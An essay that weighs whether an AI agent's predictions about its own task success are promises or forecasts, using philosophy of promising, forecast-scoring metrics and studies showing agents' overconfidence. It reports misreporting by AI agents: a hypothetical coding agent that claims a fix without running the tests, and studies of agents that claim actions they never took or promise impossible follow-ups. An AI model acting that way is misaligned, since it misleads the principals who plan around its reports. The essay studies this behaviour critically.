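# Should AI agents' predictions about their own task success be treated as promises?

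## Forecasts, promises and how forecasts are judged

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software that runs it, that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People give agents software repairs, research and office work. Before they hand over a job, or while it runs, they often want to know whether the agent will succeed, how long it will take and what it will cost, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the agent. The answer raises a question about promising, which is what it commits anyone to, and a statistical question, which is how far to trust it. Philosophers have written a good deal about promising, and software managers have long argued about both questions because they ask human programmers for the same predictions.

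Suppose an engineer finds at two o'clock that her company's checkout page rejects some cards. She gives the bug to a coding agent, which replies, "I'll have this fixed in 20 minutes." She schedules a release for half past two, tells a customer to expect it, and lets the colleague who could have fixed the bug by hand go home. At half past two the page still rejects the cards. The engineer is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that delegates a task to an agent and relies on the result. What she can fairly complain about depends on what kind of statement the agent made.

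### Two readings of one sentence

A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or of how much time or money it will take, and should be based on evidence. A promise is a statement by which the speaker takes on an obligation to someone else to do something. "I'll have this fixed in 20 minutes" could be either. Philosophers of language call this a difference in force, and the words alone do not determine it. *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat.

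The same entry gives an example derived from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in the cart. At the checkout the two lists are identical. If the cart had differed from the husband's list, he would have had to change the cart, but if it had differed from the detective's list, the detective would have had to change the list. A forecast is like the detective's list and a promise is like the husband's, so at half past two a forecaster has to correct a wrong number, while a promisor still has to do the work.

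The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that a promise creates a voluntary obligation, which the speaker owes only to the person who received the promise. Philosophers disagree about whether this obligation comes from a power to bind oneself, from a social convention or from the expectations that the speaker raises. A speaker can also promise only something in the future that is under their control. A repair may depend on a test server, a missing password or a fault in somebody else's code, so it is doubtful how much of "fixed in 20 minutes" an agent can promise.

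Someone who forecasts their own action has duties too, but performing the action is not one of them. Owens (2006), in *A Simple Theory of Promising*, imagines someone who has not quite decided whether to join an anti-war march on Saturday. On Friday he tells a friend who has hired a coach that he will very probably come and that it would be reasonable to keep him a seat. He must be sincere and have decent grounds for his forecast, so he does wrong if he knows that he always drops politics when something more amusing turns up. If Saturday's newspaper changes his mind, he must warn his friend, who can then fill the seat, but he need not march. If he had promised to come, a warning would not have discharged the obligation.

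A promise differs from a very confident forecast, as another of Owens's cases suggests. You will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I assure you that I will, because my doctor says a vaccine will keep me in bed for 48 hours. That may well be more reliable than a statement of my intentions. Still, if the doctor turns out to be wrong, I am free to go, though perhaps I should warn you first. If I had promised to stay away, I might be obliged to do so, however weak my resolve had seemed beforehand. An agent can therefore forecast a 99% chance of success without promising anything, and can make a promise by saying "I'll do it" even when its success is doubtful.

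What the engineer can fairly demand at 2.30 depends on whether the agent's sentence was a promise or a forecast. If it was a promise, she may insist on the repair, ask why it is late and look for somebody to compensate her for the missed release. A message at 2.15 saying that the work was running late would have helped her, but it would not have ended the obligation. If it was a forecast, she can ask only whether the agent looked at the code before it named a figure and whether it reported the trouble when its first repair failed. If it did both, she has no grievance about the missed time, since she chose to leave only ten minutes of slack. She has also learned something about how far to trust "20 minutes" from this agent.

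Software teams have faced a similar question. Scrum, a widely used way of organising software work in short fixed periods called sprints, used to have developers "commit" to the items they would finish in a sprint. The 2011 edition of its official guide changed the word to "forecast". *Commitment vs. Forecast*, an article on Scrum.org, explains that people respond to a broken commitment by looking for fault or even compensation, and find it easier to learn from a missed forecast. Developers still commit to handing over only fully finished work, to inspecting and adapting as they go, and to a broad goal for the sprint. Because that goal is a result, though a loosely defined one, Scrum kept some promise about outcomes as well as promises about how people work.

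Some of the confusion starts with the person who asks. McConnell observes in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* that executives who request an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan for meeting a date they have already chosen. He distinguishes an estimate, which predicts time or cost, from a target, which is what the business would like, and a commitment, which is a promise to deliver defined functions at a given quality by a given date. The engineer's half past two was a target, and the agent's 20 minutes may have been an estimate. It is not obvious that anyone made a commitment, although the customer now believes somebody did.

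A commitment can also use a different figure from the estimate. A columnist in Communications of the ACM describes giving a large project a 65% chance of meeting its stated budget. The project manager asked whether he could quote a lower price, and he could, but with a higher risk of exceeding it. In the columnist's view, an estimate is a curve of probabilities, and a commitment is the point on that curve that one promises to the customer. If the coding agent fixes bugs like this one within 20 minutes half the time and within an hour nine times in ten, both figures belong to the same forecast, and a cautious principal would promise her customer a fix within an hour.

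### What agents forecast, and when

"Fixed in 20 minutes" combines two predictions that are better kept separate, whether the agent will fix the bug and how long it will take. An agent might be nearly certain to fix the bug eventually and still have less than an even chance of fixing it within 20 minutes.

For success, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, give an exact definition. They write P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", as

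P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds on task t | I)

where I is whatever information is available at the moment of asking: the task description, the state of the code, a half-finished attempt, a proposed repair. The "I" in "I succeed" is looser than it looks. The agent that states the probability may be a separate run with different instructions, and all it has to share with the agent that does the work is the underlying model. The definition also needs a test of success. In software that is usually a set of automated checks, which a repair can pass while leaving the customer's problem in place.

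Time means runtime, the clock time an agent takes on a task. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that a language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its context. Many agents can, however, call a tool that reads a clock. Developers can discourage an agent from giving time estimates. In 2025, the standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, told it to list the steps of a plan and leave the scheduling to the user (reproduced in *Claude Code System Prompt*, 2025).

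Some researchers measure the length of a run in interactions instead of minutes. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines time-to-success as the number of interactions an agent needs to complete a task, and aims to give an upper bound on it before the run begins. Its example is an employee who wants to know how many interactions to expect before she starts the agent. If she loses patience and stops the run early, it may be impossible to tell whether the bound was right.

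Cost mostly means tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) has a coding agent predict its own token use. The agent may inspect the code first, which itself uses tokens, so the study also measures the prediction's cost as a share of the job's cost.

The principal can ask any of these questions before, during or after the work, and the answers inform different decisions. Before the work, she decides whether to delegate it. Kaddour and colleagues let the agent read the code at this stage, but not run or change it. During the work, she decides whether to let the agent continue, stop it or call in a person. Kaddour and colleagues ask the agent again after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. In *TokenCast* (2026), a forecast of token use made partway through a run covers only the tokens still to be used, including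 any the agent uses to reread its earlier messages in later steps.

After the work, time and cost are facts that can be read from a timer or a bill. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask agents how long a finished job took, but they treat this as a separate skill, retrospection. They also distinguish the ability to work for a requested length of time, which has more to do with control than with prediction. Success, however, often remains uncertain after the agent has stopped. Until the hidden tests run or a customer tries a card, "the bug is fixed" is still a forecast, and the principal has to decide whether to accept the repair or have somebody review it.

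### How to judge a stated probability

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. If an agent gives a repair a 70% chance of success and the repair fails, the forecast may still have been good, because three in ten such repairs should fail. Judging an agent's forecasts requires comparing many of them with their outcomes.

Suppose the engineer's agent has attempted ten repairs and five succeeded. Its base rate, the share of comparable tasks on which it has succeeded, is 50%. This figure depends on which tasks count as comparable, and one common way to group tasks is by how long they would take a human expert. Suppose also that two forecasters stated a probability of success for each repair in advance. Forecaster A said 50% every time. Forecaster B said 90% for each of the five repairs that succeeded and 80% for each of the five that failed.

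| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance, the five successes | 50% | 90% |
| Stated chance, the five failures | 50% | 80% |
| Average stated chance | 50% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 35 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.325 |

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success do succeed. A is calibrated because half of the tasks it rated at 50% succeeded. B is not calibrated, since all of the tasks it rated at 90% succeeded and none of the tasks it rated at 80% did.

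Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the forecaster gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Five successes and five failures make 25 such pairs. B orders all 25 correctly and scores a perfect 1. A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as random guessing would on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so B would also have scored 1 by giving the successes 2% and the failures 1%.

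Overconfidence is the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. B's average is 85% and its success rate is 50%, so it is 35 points overconfident. The measure is easy to read, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. A third forecaster who said 10% for every success and 90% for every failure would average 50% and show no overconfidence, even though every forecast favored the wrong outcome.

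The Brier score takes in both qualities at once. It codes a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and averages the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o over all N tasks:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A misses by 0.5 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. B misses by 0.1 on the successes and 0.8 on the failures, so its squared errors are 0.01 and 0.64, which average 0.325. A scores better, even though only B can tell a good task from a bad one. In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures, plus a term fixed by the base rate. For A this is 0 − 0 + 0.25. For B it is 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25. B gets the maximum credit for separating the tasks, but its miscalibration penalty is larger than that credit because it gives hopeless repairs an 80% chance of success.

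Which forecaster the engineer should prefer depends on what she wants to do. If she has time to delegate only five of the ten repairs, B identifies the five that will succeed, while A's forecasts leave her to choose at random and get two or three. If she wants to tell a customer how many of the ten will be done, A's probabilities add up to the correct number, five, while B's add up to eight and a half. If she delegates every repair with at least a 70% forecast chance of success, B's forecasts lead her to delegate all ten, including the five that will fail. B's forecasts are useful to her only if she compares them with one another, or with B's past record, instead of taking them at face value.

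Ten tasks can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge a real agent, because an agent with a true success rate of 70% will fail at least five out of ten tasks about 15% of the time.

Forecasts of time and cost raise the same two issues. If an agent always forecasts half the true runtime, its forecasts rank every job correctly and correlate perfectly with the outcomes, but a principal who plans by them will be late every time. Upper bounds, such as "no more than 40 steps", are calibrated if they hold as often as the forecaster says they will.

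### Three possible answers

Should an agent's prediction about its own success count as a promise? There are three candidate answers.

- It is a promise: whoever stands behind the statement, whether that is the agent or the company that built or deployed it, owes the principal the result, and failure is a breach.
- It is a mere forecast: it obliges nobody, and a principal who plans around it does so at her own risk.
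- It is a forecast that calls for due care and comes joined to promises about conduct: the principal is entitled to an honest, well-grounded figure and to whatever the agent can control, such as reporting failure or stopping at a budget, but not to the result itself.

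## Deciding what a forecast can bind an agent to

Whether the engineer's agent owes her a working checkout page depends partly on why saying "I will finish this" creates an obligation for anyone. Some philosophers say the obligation comes from the speaker's intention to take it on, others from the assurance the hearer receives, and others from the authority the hearer gains over the speaker. An AI agent fits some of these accounts better than others.

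### What makes a promise binding

John Searle, who helped develop the theory of speech acts in the 1960s, held that to promise is to take on an obligation by speaking with the intention of doing so. The speaker must also intend to do what they promise and be able to do it. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls promising a "normative power", meaning an ability to create duties by acts intended to create them. He thinks people have this power because it is good for them, since it helps them shape their own lives and cooperate on things that depend on trust.

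An agent's model learned from text in which people often say "I will finish this", so the agent's saying it is weak evidence that it intends to take on an obligation. Even if it does intend to, Raz's justification is hard to extend to a coding agent, which has no obvious life of its own to shape. Raz allows that institutions can hold normative powers, though for somewhat different reasons, so the company that deploys the agent is a likelier promisor than the agent.

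T. M. Scanlon puts more weight on the hearer, and is known for the view, expressed in *Promising* (Scanlon 1998), that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Other theories hold that breaking a promise is wrong because it flouts a useful social practice. Beddor's *Moorean Promises* draws on Scanlon to describe a typical promise: the speaker proposes a future action, the hearer has an interest in being sure of it, and the speaker speaks to provide that assurance. An agent's statement "I'll have this fixed in 20 minutes" seems to fit this description closely if the engineer has just said that a customer is waiting. It is doubtful whether the agent aims to assure her, but she has an interest in assurance either way.

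Critics of this approach ask why a promise gives the hearer any reason to expect performance. If the reason is that people feel obliged to keep their promises, the explanation of the obligation is circular. With an agent the difficulty is also practical, because the engineer's best reason to expect a repair is the agent's record on similar bugs. If it has repaired 70% of them, a promise gives her no reason to expect a higher rate unless promising changes how the agent works. A developer could test that by comparing runs with and without the promise.

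David Owens holds that a promise gives the hearer authority to require the action, and that people often want this authority for its own sake. A principal usually has it already, since she can tell the agent to continue, change course or stop. Being given this authority by a promise matters more when several people share an agent, because whoever holds it can also release the agent from the promise.

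Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested how six models handle this power in a simulated workplace chat. The agent promised one member of a team to do something later, such as booking a room once an agenda was final, and somebody then cancelled the request. When no written policy said who could cancel, two of the larger models dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague directly cancelled the request, mostly without asking the person they had promised. One small model made the opposite mistake, going ahead in 69% of runs after the person it had promised cancelled. The agents did better when they kept a list of their open promises. One model's accuracy rose from 49% with a written policy alone to 83% with the policy and the list. Developers can evidently build agents that respect a promisee's authority, although an agent might do so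 without owing her anything.

Liberman (2020) argues that each main family of theories of promising explains something about typical promises, but that none explains every case in which people must keep them. An agent's "I will finish this" is not a typical case, both because there are doubts about the agent's inner life and because much of what determines whether a bug gets fixed may not be up to the agent.

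### Predicting and deciding

A player can come to believe that she will lose a match by seeing from the evidence that her opponent is better, or by deciding to lose on purpose. In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) explains the difference by the question the player answers. Evidence helps her answer whether she will lose, which anyone can ask about her, while reasons such as saving her strength help her answer whether to lose, which only she can settle.

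A prediction cannot replace a decision. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in your brain and tell you it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you believe them completely, you won't walk intentionally unless you decide to.

Hieronymi disagrees with some philosophers' conclusion that people must set aside predictions about their own choices while choosing. You might be certain that you will adopt a child, because a friend who knows you well says so, and still have to decide whether to do it. A decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it, and that has little to do with certainty. For example, someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness and no way to change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but they can only plan around it.

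When an agent gives itself a 70% chance of fixing a bug, the remaining 30% can include risks it can only predict, such as the payment provider's server being down or the fault being one the model cannot understand. It can also include the risk that the agent will give up after the first failed test. The agent can do something about that risk, so it should not report it as if it were outside its control.

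Hieronymi discusses a case from Stephen White that shows how a prediction can become an excuse. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he reveals it now to impress a popular crowd. In a second version, he reveals it now because he expects a later slip to do his friend more harm. Only the first Pierre uses his own weakness to get something he would otherwise have to forgo. Similarly, an agent that expects to give up on a bug at step 50 should not give up at step 5 to save itself the trouble. But it has a good reason to tell the principal at the start, so that she can give the bug to somebody else.

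Hieronymi is writing about people, and whether an agent decides anything in her sense is debatable. But an agent does select among continuing, stopping and asking for help, and instructions affect what it selects. Kaddour and colleagues allow a separate run of the same model to supply the forecast. That run makes none of these choices, so its 70% can only be a prediction.

### Promising what one may fail to do

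Philosophers disagree about whether people may promise to do something when the evidence suggests they could well fail. One of Berislav Marušić's examples is giving up smoking. Suppose a smoker's spouse asks him to promise to quit, and he knows that most people who try do not succeed. He seems insincere if he says "I will quit" while believing he may well fail, and irrational if he believes he will succeed.

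Marušić thinks that a person trying to quit may promise to quit and believe that he will, because quitting is up to him. He should base his belief about what he will do on his reasons for doing it. He can use the failure rate to judge how hard quitting will be and how carefully he should prepare.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler illustrate this with a marathon that allocates its places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running. You cannot treat these chances alike, even though a bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. You can decide to run if you win a place, but you cannot sensibly decide to run if you still feel like it on the day, because merely wanting to stay in bed gives you no reason to abandon the decision. The evidence that people drop out is a reason to join a training group. They argue that "I will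 run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't" is an incoherent view of your own future.

A promise differs from a resolution because someone else may rely on it. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) therefore argue in *Promising to Try* that a responsible person who sees a significant chance of failure promises only to try. A friend whose old car often fails to start should promise only to try to collect you from the station, so that you know to have another way home. An Olympic luger can be wholly committed to winning and still promise her daughter only that she will try. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, agrees to write book reviews and then doesn't write them. He may resolve to write the next one, but given his record he should not invite an editor to count on it.

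Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, replies that when an action is entirely up to you, a promise to try is always wrong, because it disguises a possible choice as bad luck. He thinks this is often true of actions only partly up to you as well, and that such a promise can unfairly burden the person who receives it. In an interview with Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*, he gives the example of promising to try to be faithful. Nothing can prevent you from being faithful, so you can fail only by ceasing to try. But he sees nothing wrong with promising to try to meet someone at two o'clock if your train might be late.

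Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, agrees with D'Cruz and Kalef that promising against the evidence is wrong, but thinks it is less common than it seems. The evidence often supports believing that you will do something even though you or many others have failed at it before. You may promise only when it does. An agent that fails on half of all bugs could still have excellent evidence that it will fix a particular one if it has already reproduced the fault and found a repair that passes the tests.

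Beddor sets a higher standard by arguing that you should promise only what you know you will do. He notes that "I promise to mow your lawn, but I don't know whether I will" sounds absurd, whereas it sounds natural to say that you intend to finish some revisions by Friday but are not sure you will. On this view, an agent cannot properly promise a repair while giving it a 70% chance of success, so a principal who demands both a candid probability and a guarantee is asking for two statements the agent cannot properly make together. If the agent makes both anyway, it might still have made a promise, because Beddor accepts that a faulty promise is a promise.

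In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman (2019) is more lenient when the doubt comes from outside the promiser. A farmer may promise his farm to his daughter even though the government might seize it for a highway, as long as she knows about the risk. But he may not promise it if he doubts that he will stand up to friends who think farming is men's work, because that doubt shows either weak commitment or an unrealistic view of himself. Beddor advises a passenger on an often delayed airline to promise to take a flight scheduled to arrive at five, rather than to arrive at five.

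Although these positions differ, none of them supports an unqualified "I'll fix it" from an agent that has good reason to doubt it can fix the bug and doesn't say so. Marušić defends making an outright promise despite evidence that one may not keep it, but only when the action is up to the speaker. Liberman requires the speaker to be open about the risk.

### What is up to the agent

Suppose the engineer reads the agent's log at half past two. The payment provider's test server was down for six minutes. The agent misread a currency rule, as it did in every earlier run. It attempted a repair twice and stopped with most of its budget unspent. It reported success without running the test for foreign cards, and it sent no warning when the first repair failed.

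The outage was not up to the agent. The misreading was a fault in the agent, but that does not make it up to the agent. Liberman counts doubts about one's own capabilities as internal if one controls those capabilities and external if one does not. A human programmer could have studied the currency rule last week, whereas an agent cannot ordinarily retrain its model in the middle of a job. But the agent could have opened the documentation, continued, run the test, reported honestly and sent the warning. Here, "up to the agent" can mean just that the agent had the tools, permission and time to act otherwise, and that an instruction could have led it to do so.

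An agent breaks a promise of a result if the result does not happen, whatever the cause. A promise about conduct covers only what the agent does along the way, but keeping it can still depend on things the agent does not control, so the engineer should check what each such promise requires.

| What the agent says | What could defeat it, apart from the agent's choices |
|---|---|
| "I'll fix the bug." | Lack of ability, missing access, faults in other people's code |
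| "I'll fix it by 2.30." | Any of these, or slow tools and tests |
| "I'll run the card tests before I report a fix." | A broken test server |
| "I'll stop when I've spent $20." | No way to see what the run has cost |
| "I'll warn you at 2.15 if it isn't fixed." | No clock, or no way to run and send a message at 2.15 |

The warning is the easiest of these to promise carelessly. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment. They tested for it with 293 requests such as "Tell me when the CI run on my PR finishes", where the CI run is an automated software test. In 45.9% of their replies, four small models with no tools and no information about when they would run either promised a later action that was impossible or claimed to have done something they had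 not. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%.

Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failures to 25.0%. When they had a scheduling tool, a similar description made no difference, and they sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool. Tang and colleagues count a feasible promise as "anchored" only if the agent calls the necessary tool before its turn ends. The engineer can apply the same test by checking for a scheduled message at 2.15 before she relies on the warning.

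The question is harder when the agent could have succeeded by trying longer. Suppose it gives up after four attempts, the engineer restarts it, and the sixth attempt works. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, four attempts would fix the bug 76% of the time and ten would fix it 97% of the time. Success would then depend largely on how long the agent chose to keep trying. But attempts are seldom independent, because a model that misunderstands a bug once will often misunderstand it again. The principal also pays for every attempt. Still, what the agent can reasonably promise depends on how much it may spend.

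A promise to "try" does not resolve this, because the agent could stop at any point and say it had tried. D'Cruz and Kalef defend vague promises of effort with the example of a piano student whose teacher wants three hours of practice every day. The student cannot list in advance everything that might justify stopping, such as falling grades or depression. A coding job is easier to specify. The engineer can ask the agent to continue until the card tests pass, it has spent $20, or the time is 2.15, and then to tell her which happened.

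If the agent agrees to those terms and stops with $14 left, it has broken its promise, even if the extra money would have achieved nothing. Once it has spent $20, it can stop without breaking the promise. The next attempt might have worked, but the engineer chose the limit, so she bears that risk. If she doesn't want the agent to spend the whole budget on a hopeless bug, she can ask it to explain the problem and get her agreement before it gives up.

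Effort usually matters only because of the result. Pruss (2020), in *Promising to try*, imagines promising to try to call someone and then calling them by accident. It would be silly to call again just to have tried. If restarting the server clears the bug for good, the engineer does not want the agent to make its remaining attempts. She still wants to know that the restart cleared it, so the agent must still keep its promise to report honestly.

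### The case for calling it a promise

The best argument for treating the agent's forecast as a promise is that people rely on it. The engineer sent her colleague home because the agent said "I'll have this fixed in 20 minutes", even though nobody used the word "promise". An agent that makes an unqualified statement to someone who is visibly planning around it invites that person to rely on it, and cannot fairly claim afterwards that it was only estimating.

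The argument is weaker when the agent says "I have about a 70% chance of fixing this by half past two". The engineer then knows that she needs a backup plan for the 30% chance that it fails, and if she relies on the forecast, the agent owes her only the care and warning that any forecaster owes.

Unlike a meteorologist, an agent can also influence the outcome it forecasts, for example by working harder. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that when an action is up to us, we should use reasoning to decide what to do, rather than to discover what we will do. This is a good reason to hold an agent to more than accuracy. An agent that predicts it will skip the tests and then skips them has behaved badly, even though its forecast was correct. But the argument applies only to the extent that the agent can influence the outcome, and being able to run the tests doesn't mean it can make them pass.

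If forecasts bind no one, a company can use an agent's confident forecasts to sell it and leave customers to bear the losses. Treating those forecasts as promises would discourage bluffing, but it could also discourage agents from attempting difficult jobs or lead them to give estimates too cautious to be of much use to the principal. Promises about conduct avoid some of these problems because the principal can check them against the log whether or not the job succeeds. They do not compensate her for a missed release, however, and who should do so is partly a matter for contracts and courts.

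### The case against

A person who breaks a promise can lose money, friends or a good name, but an agent ordinarily has none of these to lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes thought that promises made in mutual trust lose their force where no power can compel both sides to keep them. An agent doesn't fear punishment, so such a power could not use that fear to compel it. On the other accounts, however, fear of the consequences is not the only reason a promise binds. The company behind the agent also has money and a reputation at stake, so it is better suited to bear the obligation.

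An agent may also not be running when its promise comes due. The run that gave the "20 minutes" forecast may have ended by half past two, and a new session may have no record of it. Software can partly solve this. A scheduler can restart the agent at the right time, and a later session can check a list of open promises to see what an earlier one undertook. People rely on similar aids. Hieronymi describes a person who cannot count on their future self and so adds incentives or arranges to avoid the temptation. Without such software, an agent should not promise to do anything after its session ends.

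The deepest objection to treating forecasts as promises is that an agent may not be able to owe anybody anything. The published work on machine commitments does not settle this. Michael and Salice (2014), in *(How) Can Robots Make Commitments?*, take a "pragmatic approach" to commitments by robots that act together with people. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests checking, for each theory of assertion, whether a machine-learning system meets its conditions, and it includes theories that treat assertion as a kind of commitment. The answer depends largely on whether such a system can follow a norm. The book suggests that philosophers can find a notion of assertion that fits machines by setting aside its specifically human features. A notion of promising widened in the same way might not carry a moral obligation.

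Computer scientists have worked for decades with a less demanding idea of commitment. Tang and colleagues adopt a version that specifies who owes an action to whom, under what condition, within what period, and what would cancel the commitment. An agent can have such a commitment regardless of its inner life, and a principal can check whether the agent did what it committed to do. This is enough to make promises about conduct useful, but it does not show that an agent would wrong the principal by breaking one.

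If the agent cannot owe her anything, its words may instead commit the company, just as a shop assistant's "It will be ready on Tuesday" can commit the shop. Tang and colleagues note that, by a standard result in this field, one agent cannot directly commit another. By that standard, an agent that says "A colleague will call you back" makes an empty commitment unless it can pass the request to a colleague. For the same reason, "We guarantee a fix by 2.30" commits the company only if the company has given the agent authority to say it.

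## Judging a stated chance of success

A forecaster should have decent grounds for a forecast, whether or not it counts as a promise. When a coding agent tells the engineer that it has a 70% chance of fixing her checkout page, those grounds should include some idea of what the agent can and cannot do. Much of the research on whether models have such an idea starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues called the predicted probability P(IK), for "probability that I know".

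Kaddour and colleagues extend this idea to agents with P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which is harder to estimate. A model can check whether it knows the capital of France by trying to recall it. But to judge whether it can fix a bug, it has to predict a long series of edits, commands and tests, in code it may not have read yet.

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. Three models each attempted every task. For each model, a separate agent built on that model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. During the work, it could read what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it read the task and the finished patch (the proposed code changes) but could not run the tests.

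| Average stated chance of success | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All but one of these averages are too high, most by 30 points or more. Newer models have replaced all three, but few other studies have followed the same jobs from beginning to end.

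### Before the work

Before starting work, Gemini put its chance of success at 99% on average, but it fixed only 22% of the bugs. Its forecasts hardly varied from task to task, and its AUROC was 0.53, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. GPT and Claude did somewhat better, at 0.62 and 0.64. With only 100 tasks, however, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so their forecasts could have been anything from useless to fairly good at predicting which tasks would succeed.

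*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used a much larger sample of much smaller tasks, 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark, each of which a model solves in a single reply. The researchers asked the model to state, without solving the problem, how likely it was to solve it correctly in one attempt. They also warned it that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a costly mistake. The model attempted the problem in a separate run. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem there first and then reported its confidence in a finished answer.

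Despite the warning, every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. More capable models predicted their own success better only in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell and AUROC appeared to rise with general ability. The Claude models also had more room to improve, since most had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

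When Barkan and colleagues offered models paid work with a penalty for failure, the models' decisions to accept it closely followed the probabilities of success they stated. Errors in these forecasts therefore matter for what agents do as well as for what they tell the principal.

Asking other models for a second opinion before the work would not have helped much either. The three models in the SWE-bench Pro study agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, presumably because the models mostly agreed that attempts at hard tasks would succeed.

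The engineer would have done better to ignore the forecasts and use the agent's record, if she had one. Predicting each model's actual success rate for every task would have given Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own forecasts before the work scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but the gaps are so large that a rough figure from earlier jobs would still have beaten the forecasts.

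### While the agent works

Once the agent has started, the engineer may want to know whether to let it continue. A drop in the agent's forecast would help her if it happened mainly in attempts that were going to fail. In the SWE-bench Pro study, forecasts dropped in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but in successful and unsuccessful attempts alike. The average forecast for successes stayed within about five points of the average for failures throughout.

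Claude's forecasts dropped slightly more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in attempts that failed (38 points). The relationship was weak, but an engineer who stopped Claude whenever its forecast fell sharply would have gained nothing, and might have stopped more successful attempts than failing ones. Gemini did better, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point, although its forecasts remained far too high.

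An agent that lowers its forecasts as it works can look better calibrated without getting any better at telling which attempts will succeed. GPT's average forecast was 35 points above its success rate before the work and 12 points above it three quarters of the way through. But its AUROC at that later stage was still 0.53, so the forecasts gave the engineer almost no help in deciding which attempts to stop.

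Barkan and colleagues asked AI agents to estimate their own chance of success as they worked. They gave ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic's Claude family, 499 repair tasks from the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. After every call, it had to state the chance that it would complete the repair with the calls it had left. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than successful repairs. Each agent gave a final estimate after submitting its repair.

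The researchers expected forecasts to improve as the agents got to know the code. For most models this did not happen:

- All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, on average, as they worked. Their AUROC rose early in the job and later fell below where it had begun. They quickly became confident about tasks that they went on to complete, but then slowly became confident about the tasks they would fail as well.
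- Most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at telling successes from failures. The exception was GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched on.
- GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially.

Models that reason at length before they act did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. Several Sonnet models recovered some of their lost discrimination when they had to reflect on their repair after submitting it. But only four of the ten models, all four from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first tool call.

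The two studies seem to disagree about Claude, since Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell during the work while the Sonnet models' forecasts rose. One possible reason is that the falling forecasts came from a separate agent, which read another agent's half-finished work and was told to look for signs of confusion. The rising forecasts came from agents in the middle of their own work. The models and tasks also differed, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A change in a Claude model's forecast was not a dependable sign of how the job would end in either study.

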